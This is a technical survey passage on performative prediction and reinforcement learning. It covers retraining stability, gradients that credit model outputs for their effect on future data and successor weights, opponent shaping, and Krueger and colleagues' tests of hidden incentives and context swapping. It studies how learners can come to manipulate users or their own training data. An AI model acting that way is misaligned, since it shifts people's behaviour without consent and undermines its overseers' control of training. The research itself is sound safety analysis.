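Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under three conditions, which Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate:

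- The loss curves upwards in θ everywhere, with a curvature of at least m.
- The curvature is never more than M.
- Changing the parameters by a distance d moves the data by at most εd. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one has to move data points to turn one distribution into the other.

If εM/m is less than 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining closes at least a fixed fraction of the distance to it. Hardt's video platform meets this condition. Squared error has the same curvature everywhere, so M/m = 1, and the prediction moves watch time with strength ε = 0.5, so each refit halves the distance to the stable prediction. The theorem does not cover the loss zθ, which has no curvature, or a neural network, whose loss is not convex in its parameters.

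A stable model may not exist. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts more than one half and 1 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. Whatever the model predicts, a different prediction would have been better, so repeated retraining on the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps in the outcome arise when an institution acts on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Students just below the threshold are much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

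Farina and Perdomo get around this by letting the company choose at random among several versions of the model. They measure an algorithm's *regret*, the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the company can deploy one of the algorithm's past versions, picked uniformly at random, and with enough rounds this mixture is as close to stable as the company likes. The theorem holds however people react. Finding a single stable model, by contrast, can belong to a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm.

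Retraining on all past data instead of the latest batch often has low regret. In the example with the cutoff, its predictions start at 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and settle toward 0.5. Keeping old logs thus steadies the input channel, much as it prevents collapse in repeated fine-tuning. But the resulting mixture of models is stable, not necessarily optimal. Ordinary gradient descent also has low regret on convex losses, yet in the example with loss zθ it settles at −0.5, while the optimum is −0.25.

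### Estimating how the data react

To follow the full gradient, the company must estimate the shift term. Izzo and colleagues' *performative gradient descent* assumes that the data follow a known type of distribution with an unknown summary, such as a mean, that depends on θ. It estimates this summary from the log of each recent version of the model and compares the estimates. If the mean was 0.50 at θ = 0 and 0.45 at θ = −0.05, the estimated slope is 1, and the shift term follows from the formula.

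The algorithm needs at least as many past versions of the model as the model has parameters, so in this form it can't be used for a language model. The convergence proof covers only the case of one parameter, normally distributed data with a fixed variance, and a convex performative loss.

*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021), a second paper by the same group, suggests a way to reduce the number of versions. People usually respond to something simpler than a model's individual parameters, such as a credit score, so it may be enough to estimate how the data change with that one quantity and get the rest by the chain rule. For the spreadsheet assistant, the quantity could be π(B). If 70% of next questions were easy when π(B) was 0.30 and 54% when it was 0.46, the slope is −1, and the missing part of the gradient is −0.126. If the versions are deployed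 one after another, though, the effect of a busy season or a new competitor would look like an effect of the model.

The same paper deals with users who take several rounds to adapt. The state of the data after round t, μₜ, depends on the deployed model and on the previous state, μₜ = m(θ, μₜ₋₁). If the company keeps deploying the same model, the long-run effect of θ on the data is

dμ*/dθ = (1 − ∂m/∂μ)⁻¹ ∂m/∂θ

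If users close a tenth of the gap to their eventual behaviour each week, ∂m/∂μ is 0.9, and a measurement after one week shows a tenth of the eventual effect. In the spreadsheet example, the measured influence would be −0.013 instead of −0.126, and the total gradient would be +0.071, which still favours B. The paper's method, stateful performative gradient descent, estimates both derivatives from the recent history of deployments, so it need not wait for users to settle after each one.

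The score form of the shift term is also noisy, because it multiplies each loss by a quantity that varies widely between data points. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with an estimator based on how the model moves each data point. In the example with loss zθ, raising θ by a small amount raises every z by the same amount, and this shift in z changes each loss by θ times that amount. Every record therefore gives the exact shift term. At θ = −0.25 and a data variance of 1, the score form has a standard deviation of 0.36 per record, which is larger than the magnitude of the term it estimates. In the paper's Gaussian example, the score form's disadvantage grows with the number of dimensions, even with the best baseline.

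This estimator requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the data, which doesn't exist for discrete data such as text and clicks. A company that trains a chatbot on its logs can therefore use only the score form or direct comparisons between deployed versions.

### Performative reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends these ideas to Markov decision processes whose rewards and transitions depend on the deployed policy. A stable policy is the best one for the process that its own deployment creates. Stability accounts for the effects of actions on later states, as the classical policy gradient does, but not for how deploying a different policy would change the process itself, as happens when users react to an assistant's reputation.

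Their example has one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action a with probability θ, then a earns 1/2 − εθ and b earns 1/2 + εθ. For instance, b could be a listener's favourite song and a an unfamiliar one, where some variety makes the favourite more enjoyable. With ε = 0.1, the average reward is highest at θ = 1/4, where a earns 0.475, b earns 0.525 and the average is 0.5125. An algorithm that treats these rewards as fixed finds that b is better and plays a less often. As a becomes rarer, b's advantage shrinks, and at θ = 0 both actions earn 0.5. That policy is stable but slightly worse than the optimum. In general, the average reward is 1/2 at the stable policy and 1/2 + ε/8 at the optimum. Over an endless sequence with discount factor γ, both are divided by 1 − γ.

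Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if rewards and transitions change gradually with the policy and training adds a strong enough penalty for concentrating on a few actions. For the two-action example with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, their condition requires a penalty weight above 2,400, which would keep the policy at an almost even split between a and b regardless of the rewards. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may converge with a much weaker penalty, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

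Randomising over models removes the need for such conditions in performative prediction. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that whether it also does so here depends on the kind of stability required. A mixture of policies is *locally* stable if no small change of policy would improve the average reward in the environments the mixture creates, and Mandal's algorithm finds such a mixture however users react. A mixture is *globally* stable if no other policy would do better in those environments, and in some settings no such mixture exists.

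Mandal's counterexample is a chain of steps with two actions at each. The simplest version has two steps, where one action is safe and the other ends the session without a reward. The environment is always the one in which the deployed policy does worse, so which action is safe depends on the policy. A mixture of two nearly even policies, one leaning slightly towards action 1 and the other towards action 2, faces each environment half the time and succeeds in about 25% of sessions. Always choosing action 1 at only one step leaves the success rate at 25%. Always choosing it at both steps would raise the rate to 50%, because it would succeed in every session where action 1 is safe. A training method that improves the policy through small changes would never find this improvement.

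Global stability is reachable to within a gap of at most γε_P/(1−γ)³ if transitions can vary only within a limited range, ε_P. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this upper bound is 9, while the largest possible total reward is 10. Mandal also proves that an algorithm that learns from a limited number of sampled sessions cannot avoid some gap proportional to ε_P, but the lower bound is about 0.01 in this case. The true gap could be anywhere between the two bounds. Neither kind of stability credits rival policies for the environments they would create themselves.

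Two papers from 2025 aim at the performatively optimal policy instead. Basu and colleagues extend the policy gradient theorem to environments that respond to the policy:

∇V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( A(sₜ,aₜ) (∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + ∇ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)) + ∇r(sₜ,aₜ) ) ]

Here V is the expected discounted reward, A is the advantage, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. Without the ∇ log P and ∇r terms, this is the classical formula. The example of the spreadsheet assistant with a reputation requires the ∇ log P term, and the two-song example requires the ∇r term. Basu and colleagues evaluate these terms exactly by using environments whose transitions and rewards are known functions of the policy's parameters. A chatbot operator has no such functions for its users.

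Their convergence guarantee is also weak. In that known-form setting, the final policy can fall short of the optimum by up to R/(1−γ), plus an error that shrinks with training, where R is the largest possible absolute reward. Total rewards lie between −R/(1−γ) and R/(1−γ), so a policy that earns nothing on average already meets this bound. The experiment is more encouraging. In a small simulated grid world, the new method reached an average return of about 18 after 1,000 iterations, while a retraining method that aims at stability stayed near 0. The retraining method was the only benchmark available, and its policy hardly changed between iterations, as intended.

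Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, prove a stronger result with a method that does not need a formula for the environment. The method perturbs the policy slightly in a random direction and its opposite, deploys both versions, and measures the total reward of each in the environment it creates. The difference gives the slope of the true objective along that direction, including every effect on users. Under their conditions, the method can get as close to the optimum as desired, but the number of deployed variants grows roughly with the fourth power of the required precision, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many.

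The conditions are that users' reactions change smoothly with the policy, that every state comes up often enough under any policy, and that training includes a bonus for varied outputs large enough to outweigh how strongly users react to changes in the policy. The bonus is part of the objective, so it changes what counts as optimal. With the bonus weight of 0.5 used in Chen and Huang's simulation, the best policy in the spreadsheet example gives B 40% of the time, although always giving A earns the most accepted answers. The more strongly users react, the larger the bonus has to be, and the further the result can be from the policy with the highest reward.

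Comparing deployed versions does work when users react to reputation. Suppose the company serves one group of users a version with π(B) = 0.25 and another group a version with π(B) = 0.35. Users accept an average of 1.25 answers in the first group and 1.23 in the second, which gives the slope of −0.042 on s. The company needs about 9,000 users in each group before the difference is twice its standard error, and this tests only one of the billions of parameter directions in a language model.

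The groups must also be separate communities. If their members talk to each other, both groups form the same impression of the assistant and ask the same mix of questions. The next answers then succeed 72% of the time in both, and the groups differ only in how often the spreadsheet answers succeed, 50% against 54%. An ordinary A/B test on one population would therefore make the version that gives B more often look better, even though a full switch to it would lower the total.

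## Crediting an output for its effect on the next model's weights

Today's outputs would affect tomorrow's rewards through the next model's weights even if users never changed what they ask. The two-round gradient omits this effect because it assumes that the company keeps the same model. Linking each user's records doesn't measure the effect either. After retraining, users who received different answers in round one all talk to the same new model, so comparing them doesn't show how those answers changed it.

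### Differentiating through the training job

Write the training job as a function U that takes the current parameters θ and the sampled log τ and returns the next parameters:

θ′ = U(θ, τ)

U covers everything the job does, including the filter, the loss and the number of steps. Let J₂(θ′) be the average reward that a model with parameters θ′ earns in round two on a fixed mix of inputs. The current model produces the log τ with probability P(τ;θ), so the expected reward in round two is

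Σ_τ P(τ;θ) J₂(U(θ,τ))

The parameters θ appear in the probability of the log and again inside U. The product rule, together with ∇P = P ∇ log P, gives

∇E[r₂] = E[ r₂ Σᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ) ] + E[ (∂U/∂θ)ᵀ ∇J₂(θ′) ]

where r₂ is the average reward in round two. The expectation that contains the score terms is the *training-data term*. It raises the probability of outputs that, as training examples, lead to a better next model. The expectation that contains ∂U/∂θ is the *carry-over term*. It holds the log fixed and measures how a small change in θ passes through the training job into θ′ and changes the reward there.

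### An example with two answers

Suppose a model gives answers C and D with equal probability, and in round one users accept each half the time. For simplicity, suppose the log contains a single output. If the user accepts it, the company trains the next model to give only that answer; otherwise, it leaves the model unchanged. Before round two, a software update moves a menu that C mentions, and users now accept C 20% of the time and D 80% of the time.

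| Round one | Probability | Next model | Acceptance in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts C | 0.25 | Always C | 20% |
| User rejects C | 0.25 | Unchanged | 50% |
| User accepts D | 0.25 | Always D | 80% |
| User rejects D | 0.25 | Unchanged | 50% |

Let s be the log-odds of C against D. The score term is then 0.5 for C and −0.5 for D. Users like both answers equally, so the policy gradient on the first log is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.

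For the training-data term, average the last column over the user's two possible reactions. A first-round C leads to an acceptance rate of 35% in round two, and a first-round D to 65%. The term is therefore

0.5 × 0.35 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.5 = −0.075

After an acceptance, the next model gives a single answer whatever s was, so the contribution to the carry-over term is zero. After a rejection, s passes unchanged into the next model. Raising s increases the probability of C at a rate of 0.25, and each unit of probability moved from D to C lowers acceptance by 0.6, so the contribution is 0.25 × (−0.6) = −0.15. Rejections happen half the time, so the carry-over term is 0.5 × (−0.15) = −0.075.

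The full gradient is −0.15. Before retraining, the expected acceptance rate in round two is 0.8 − 0.6π(C), and its slope in s is also −0.6 × 0.25 = −0.15.

If the user happens to accept C, the company ends up with a model that always gives C, which users reject 80% of the time. Later policy-gradient updates can't fix this, because D no longer appears in the log.

The company can compute the full gradient only after round two, when it has already replaced θ. That gradient is useful for the next round only if similar changes recur, and a menu may move only once. Most methods that compute such terms therefore train on many simulated pairs of rounds.

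### How the training job splits the credit

How much of the gradient falls in each term depends on U. The same two answers give, on a large log:

| Training job | Training-data term | Carry-over term |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted-only gradient step, learning rate 0.1 | −0.002 | −0.148 |
| Accepted-only fine-tuning to convergence | −0.150 | 0 |

The total stays at −0.15 because users accept C and D equally often in round one, so in expectation the next model gives C as often as the current one does.

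For a single gradient step, U(θ,τ) = θ + ηg, and ∂U/∂θ is the identity matrix plus η times the second derivatives of the training objective. With a small η, the carry-over term is nearly the same as ∇J₂, the ordinary policy gradient of the next round. A company that retrains every few hours computes that gradient anyway, one round late, but ordinary retraining never computes the training-data term. If training instead runs to convergence, the next model doesn't depend directly on the old parameters, so the current model influences it only through the log.

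### The price of crediting a whole log

Estimating the training-data term directly takes many retraining runs. The formula multiplies the sum of all the score terms in a log by one number, the average reward of the next model, so each run yields only one estimate, however many users the company has. In the row with fine-tuning to convergence, a baseline of 0.5 and as many answers in round two as in round one, a single estimate of the −0.15 has a standard deviation of about 0.36 at any log size, because a larger log contains more outputs but each has less influence. The company would need about 23 retraining runs, each with its own log and deployment, before the average was twice its standard error.

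There is a cheaper way if the training job is simple enough to differentiate. After one gradient step on N records, the effect of an accepted output yᵢ on the next model's reward is approximately

(η/N) ∇J₂(θ′) · ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

An output thus receives positive credit if its score term points in the same direction as the next round's policy gradient. An accepted C receives −0.075η/N and an accepted D receives +0.075η/N. The company needs only an estimate of ∇J₂, which it can get from 1,000 answers in the next log with a standard error of about 0.006.

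*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) describes a working version for language models. One model writes training texts, and a separate target model trains on them. The writer's reward for each text is the derivative of the target's score with respect to that text's weight in training. The formula above assumes plain gradient descent. In the experiments, the writer's texts trained the target well when the rewards came from differentiating through Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, but not when they came from differentiating through plain gradient descent. A company would therefore have to differentiate through the optimiser it uses.

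### Meta-learning

Both terms first appeared in research on *meta-learning*, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. One method, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), looks for starting parameters from which a few gradient steps on a new task produce a good policy. It runs the starting policy on a task, updates it on those samples, measures the reward of the updated policy, and differentiates that reward back through the update.

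*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang et al., 2018) points out that MAML keeps only the carry-over term. MAML treats the samples used for the update as given, although the starting policy produced them. The paper's method, E-MAML, adds the missing score term and multiplies it by the reward earned after the update. The reward earned before the update matters only through its effect on the update, so the starting policy can do badly without penalty if its mistakes help improve the updated policy.

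Stadie and colleagues tested E-MAML on mazes and on Krazy World, a grid game whose tile meanings and controls change from task to task. In Krazy World, E-MAML learned faster than MAML and tried more of the tile types, but MAML eventually reached a similar score. In the mazes, E-MAML ended up ahead of MAML, though methods based on networks with memory beat both. Stadie and colleagues expected E-MAML's added credit term to encourage exploration, but left open whether that explains the gains. According to *MAME* (2019), a later method called ProMP assigned this credit more efficiently and reduced the variance of the gradient.

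In *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) derive the same two terms for a case closer to retraining, where the task changes after the data are collected. Their method collects samples on one task, updates the policy and measures its reward on the next task. In one experiment, two legs of a simulated six-legged robot gradually weakened over seven episodes. The meta-learned policy did worse than the other policies in the first episode but much better by the sixth and seventh. In RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game, the meta-learned policy kept improving against opponents that grew stronger every round. Policies given ordinary continued training also learned to compete when they had more than about 50 episodes per round, so the advantage of meta-learning was largest when data were scarce.

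Companies with large logs are in the opposite situation, and the method's drawbacks would also be greater for them. The second derivatives made training about ten times slower. Training also had to run each task twice, once with the old policy and once with the updated one, which isn't possible with live users. During execution, Al-Shedivat and colleagues replaced the extra run with importance weights on past experience. They also started every update from the same initial parameters, because training through a chain of successive updates was unstable and often diverged. A company that trains each version from the previous one has such a chain. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, could not reproduce the RoboSumo results with the default reward settings.

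### Learning next to other learners

A model's outputs can also train someone else's model. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, study two agents that learn while playing against each other. Their method, LOLA, maximises an agent's reward after the other agent has taken one learning step. With θ¹ and θ² for the two agents' parameters, V¹ and V² for their expected rewards and η for the other agent's learning rate, the gradient gains the term

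η (∇_θ² V¹)ᵀ ∇_θ¹ ∇_θ² V²

The mixed derivative measures how agent 1's parameters change agent 2's learning step, and ∇_θ² V¹ converts that change into reward for agent 1. Estimating the mixed derivative from sampled games involves multiplying agent 2's reward by both agents' score terms.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per move and mutual defection −2, two ordinary learners ended at −1.98. Two LOLA learners reached −1.06 with exact gradients and −1.17 with sampled ones, usually by copying the other player's last move. In a harder coin-collecting game, LOLA agents picked up coins of their own colour, the cooperative choice, about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when each agent had to estimate the other's parameters from its behaviour.

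*COLA* (2022) objects that LOLA assumes the other agent learns by plain gradient steps, so its prediction is wrong for any other kind of learner, including another LOLA agent. LOLA can also push agents away from stable solutions. A company that differentiates through its own training job doesn't have to guess how the model will learn, because it wrote the job. It would have to guess if a competitor trained on its model's published outputs.

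Foerster and colleagues have agents play many games with fixed policies and learn only between batches. They compare this with a fleet of self-driving cars whose data is periodically used to train a new policy for the fleet, but they did not test such a fleet. Their method, LOLA, leaves out the effect of an agent's actions on its own later parameters.

Kim and colleagues' method, Meta-MAPG, includes the training-data term by multiplying the score terms of the agent's initial actions by later reward. It also multiplies the score terms of later actions by later reward, tracing them back through the agent's own updates (the carry-over term) and through the other agents' updates (the counterpart of LOLA's term). In the prisoner's dilemma, removing either the part for the agent's own learning or the part for the other agent's learning lowered the reward.

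In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy trained with this gradient cooperated at first, then defected once the other agent had learned to cooperate. In rock-paper-scissors, the trained policy lost slightly in the first two rounds and won much more later. A policy gradient on the first round alone would have trained out both early sacrifices. When two policies controlled the front and back legs of one simulated robot and shared a reward, the gradient term for the other agent's learning made little difference, because the other agent was already learning behavior that benefited both.

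### Language models

Several recent methods compute part of this gradient for language models. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) trains a model so that one fine-tuning step on a text has the same effect as putting the text in the prompt. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) trains a model so that a gradient step on a set of documents makes it better at answering questions about them. Both differentiate through the update, which gives the carry-over term. The texts come from outside the model, so there are no model outputs to credit.

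In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compute the other half, the credit an output earns for the training it supplied. Their system, SEAL, has a model read a passage and write notes on it, fine-tunes a copy on the notes, and tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. The notes that helped most become training examples for the note-writing model. This is accepted-only fine-tuning in which the next model's test score replaces a user's click. Zweiger and colleagues treat that score as fixed with respect to the current parameters, which drops the carry-over term.

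A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after fine-tuning on the passage alone. Adding the model's own notes raised this to 39.7% before SEAL's training and 47.0% after it. Notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. On a few visual puzzles, chosen because a small Llama model could solve them after suitable fine-tuning, the share of successful updates rose from 20% to 72.5%. So a language model can learn from the training-data term to write better training data for itself, at least when a test with known answers follows each update.

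A deployed chatbot has no such test for most of its replies, and each training run uses thousands of them. Scoring one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds because it required fine-tuning and testing a model. At that speed, scoring a million logged replies one after another would take about a year or more. Old scores also become outdated because they measure how much an output helped an earlier model. Importance weights correct for changes in an output's probability but not in its reward, so Zweiger and colleagues sampled and scored new notes with the current model. When they updated one model on a series of passages, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined.

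A method can also credit an output for its effect on the next model's weights without differentiating through the training update. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) argue that existing methods such as LOLA do not carry over directly to language models, partly because they need higher-order derivatives. In their experiments, two copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model played simple repeated games in five episodes of 20 moves. One copy updated its parameters after each episode, while the other updated only after all five, on its total reward. The slower copy's total reward therefore reflected its effect on the faster copy's learning, and it learned to steer that learning to its own advantage. Population-based training, which copies the best of several models, also works without differentiating through the update.

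The slower copy in these games influenced another model's weights, not its own successor's. No research published in 2025 or 2026 seems to describe a company computing the training-data term or the carry-over term from a deployed language model's logs, though companies do not publish everything about their training.

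## How long-horizon rewards and model selection bring the influence back in

A company can reward outputs for their influence on later data even if its training code contains only the ordinary per-round update, with none of these extra gradient terms. It can do this by training on delayed rewards, choosing between finished models by how well they perform after some weeks of use, or pooling logs from model versions whose users were in different moods.

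### Rewards that arrive late

Suppose the company gives each answer a reward of 1 if the user comes back within a month and 0 otherwise. The training job uses this reward exactly as it would use a click, but the reward now depends on how the answer affected the user during that month, so the update credits the answer for part of its influence through the input channel.

In the spreadsheet example, suppose that 60% of users who receive answer A come back, compared with 59.5% of those who receive B. The gradient of the return rate with respect to s, the log-odds of B against A, is 0.21 × (−0.005), or about −0.001, while the gradient of the acceptance rate is +0.084. If the company adds the two rewards together, training favours B when a returning user counts for less than 80 accepted answers, and A when a returning user counts for more. Someone who keeps using an assistant may well accept more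 than 80 answers in a year, so a company that set the weight by a user's long-term value could train its model to give the answer that users accept half as often.

Late rewards are also very noisy, because a single answer has little effect on whether someone returns. The company needs about 25 records of the spreadsheet question before the acceptance gradient is twice its standard error, and about 180,000 before the return-rate gradient is.

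A reward for a whole session credits every answer with everything the user accepted, including before that answer. The earlier acceptances only add noise, but the later ones include the answer's effect on what the user asks next. Suppose a session has 20 answers, users accept each about half the time, and each answer affects only itself and the one after it. A reward that counts only an answer and the one after it then captures the whole effect, with a tenth of the variance of the session total.

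### Choosing how many later rewards count

This trade-off between noise and reach is the subject of work by Mathur, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Policy Gradients for RL in LLMs*. In a conversation with n steps, let aₜ be the model's message at step t and rₜ the reward at that step. Their update follows

E[ Σₜ (Σ_{ℓ∈Rₜ} r_ℓ) ∇ log π(aₜ | conversation so far) ]

where Rₜ is the set of steps whose rewards count towards message t. If Rₜ contains only step t, the policy is *greedy*. If it contains step t and the following K − 1 steps, the policy looks K steps ahead, and if it contains all remaining steps, the formula is the ordinary policy gradient for the whole conversation.

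Mathur and colleagues prove that the estimate settles faster around its average when Rₜ contains fewer rewards. But the average changes whenever a message affects rewards outside the set. In the example where users ask harder questions after B, a one-answer window gives a more precise estimate of a gradient that points away from the higher total.

The method needs a reward for each step. If the company has only a judge that scores whole conversations, it can have the judge score each partial conversation and use the increase at step t as rₜ. When scores can fall, Mathur and colleagues replace each score with the highest one so far. If the judge's scores run 0.3, 0.7, 0.5, the step rewards are then 0.3, 0.4 and 0, so the message that made the conversation worse gets no penalty.

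They tested the method on models that played a character, such as a student with a tutor or a patient with a therapist, in conversations averaging 23 steps. The reward was whether a language model judged each message consistent with the character. They trained on 5,200 logged conversations in each setting, and then had the trained model hold new conversations with a simulated partner. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of consistent messages was:

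| Steps counted | Untrained | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 79.9% | 62.3% | 93.0% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 88.1% | 97.6% |
| Patient | 56.1% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 93.7% | 83.5% | 86.9% | 78.5% |
| Casual chat | 76.0% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 98.5% | 83.1% | 95.8% | 86.7% |

Counting every step worked best for the student, and counting three steps worked best for the other two. The greedy student did worse than the untrained model. Scores jump between neighbouring windows, especially in casual chat, so some of these differences are probably noise. Mathur and colleagues also say they never formally showed that lower variance explains the gains.

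With a Llama model, they varied the amount of data. With 50 conversations, the greedy policy was best in all settings. With 500, looking a few steps ahead worked best, and with the full data set the student again did best when all later rewards counted. They conclude that the best window grows with the amount of data, and offer this as a rule for setting K.

The experiments kept the window inside a single conversation, but the steps in the formula could equally be one user's sessions over several months. A company that follows the rule will then lengthen its window as its logs grow. If it picks K by trying several values and keeping the one that performs best, it may start rewarding influence on users without anyone having decided to.

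### Choosing between finished models

Companies often train several candidate models and launch the one that does best in a trial. If the trial is a two-week A/B test, the launch decision is based on outcomes over those two weeks, whatever credit window the training job used.

Suppose a company trains ten candidates with a one-answer window, using different random seeds. Training raises the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.32 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across candidates. The company tests each candidate with 10,000 users on a spreadsheet question and the question after it, then keeps the candidate whose users accepted the most answers. If users ask harder questions after B, they accept 1.3 − 0.2π(B) answers on average, so candidates that give B less often tend to win. The winner gives B with a probability of about 0.25. Selection therefore lowers the probability by about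 0.07, which more than reverses the increase from training, even though no training record included credit for the second question.

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests that isolate this effect. In each, a learner can do its task as intended or improve its future score by changing the data. A learner passes if it ignores the second option.

The supervised test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected loss at the current step. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for y₂ was above 0.5, in which case y₁ is zero. The learner can therefore make y₁ easy to predict at the next step by mispredicting y₂ at the current one.

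With σ² = 1, the honest predictions have an average total loss of 2. Predicting 0 for y₁ and just over 0.5 for y₂ adds 0.25 to the loss on y₂ but removes the loss of 1 on y₁, for a total of 1.25. Plain gradient descent still passed the test. It moves the prediction for y₂ towards zero because 0 is a better guess than 0.5 on each step's data. The lower loss on y₁ comes a step later and produces no gradient for y₂.

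The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The reward at each step is:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current step's reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained a one-parameter policy with REINFORCE and a discount factor of 0, so that only the current reward counted. They wanted it to defect, because a learner that cooperates must be taking the next step into account. The plain learner almost always passed this test too.

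The experiments then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% of the learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes training settings such as the learning rate. Learners were ranked by their loss or reward at the last of the T steps. The loss function, the rewards and the discount factor of 0 stayed the same, but many learners now failed both tests. Failures were most common with large populations, which more often contain an unusually far-sighted learner to copy, and with small values of T, which allow more rounds of copying.

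Population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1 and the ranking used only the current reward. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example in which five learners all cooperate until learner 1 starts to defect. Their example covers the first two steps. Applying the same rules for a few more, and leaving out any other training, gives:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copying after the step |
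|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 overwrites 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 2 overwrites 1 |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 overwrites 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 overwrites 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 overwrites 2 |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | 3 overwrites 2 |

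From step 7 on, every learner cooperates again. Defecting raises a learner's reward once, but afterwards the learner is in an environment it has made worse, where it ranks below its competitors. A learner's current reward therefore reflects its past behaviour, and ranking learners by current reward selects for good past behaviour.

To check that this was not specific to population-based training, they replaced the copying step with a second REINFORCE loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps. This loop also produced cooperation, but only when T was greater than 1.

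### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. With N learners and N copies, a learner returns to a copy only after N steps. If N is larger than T, the learners are ranked before any of them can benefit from a change it made. The change instead benefits the next learner in that copy, which raises a competitor's rank.

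Context swapping reduced cooperation and deliberate misprediction to nearly the level of plain training. The main exception was a population of 10 with T = 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

With swapping, each of the ten spreadsheet candidates would answer the second question for users who got their first answer from another candidate. A candidate that often gives B would then earn more on the first question, while another candidate would get the harder second questions. The winner would give B with a probability of about 0.37 instead of 0.25, so selection would now push in the same direction as training.

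Krueger and colleagues also tried the remedy in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. Users become more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interests them, and seeing a topic always increases their interest in it. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without copying the most accurate learners every ten steps.

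The simulated users change under any recommender, and after a few hundred steps the audience had usually shrunk to a single type. Copying the most accurate learners improved accuracy, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster and increased the total change in interests. At the same accuracy, learners from populations with copying had changed their users more than plain learners had when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

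Context swapping slowed learning in the plain recommenders and had no noticeable effect on how much the copied ones changed their users. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuited to this environment because the 20 audiences drift apart, so the best recommendations for one stop being the best for another. Real user groups also differ, so a company that rotated candidates among them could have the same problem. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality", and its results hold only if the mix of users starts out nearly even and changes faster than individual interests. It supports the claim that selecting on accuracy can increase a recommender's influence on its users, but gives little indication of how large the increase would be on a real site.

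### Logs pooled from several versions

An update can also credit influence by mistake, without a long window or any selection. Krueger and colleagues trained a Q-learner on the prisoner's dilemma. The learner tracks each action's average reward and usually takes the action with the higher average. It took a random action 10% of the time, and its discount factor was 0. In 3 of 5 runs, it cooperated 80–90% of the time.

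The result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 learners mostly cooperated, and they did so only when the experimenters started them in the cooperative state with an invented memory of having been punished for defecting. Learners given an ordinary start always learned to defect. The learners that did cooperate, though, kept cooperating in runs of 50,000 steps.

The mistake comes from averaging over periods in which the learner behaved differently. Take 1,000 steps from a version that cooperates 90% of the time and 1,000 from a version that cooperates 10% of the time:

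| | Cooperate: records | Average reward | Defect: records | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 900 | −0.10 | 100 | +0.40 |
| Version 2 | 100 | −0.90 | 900 | −0.40 |
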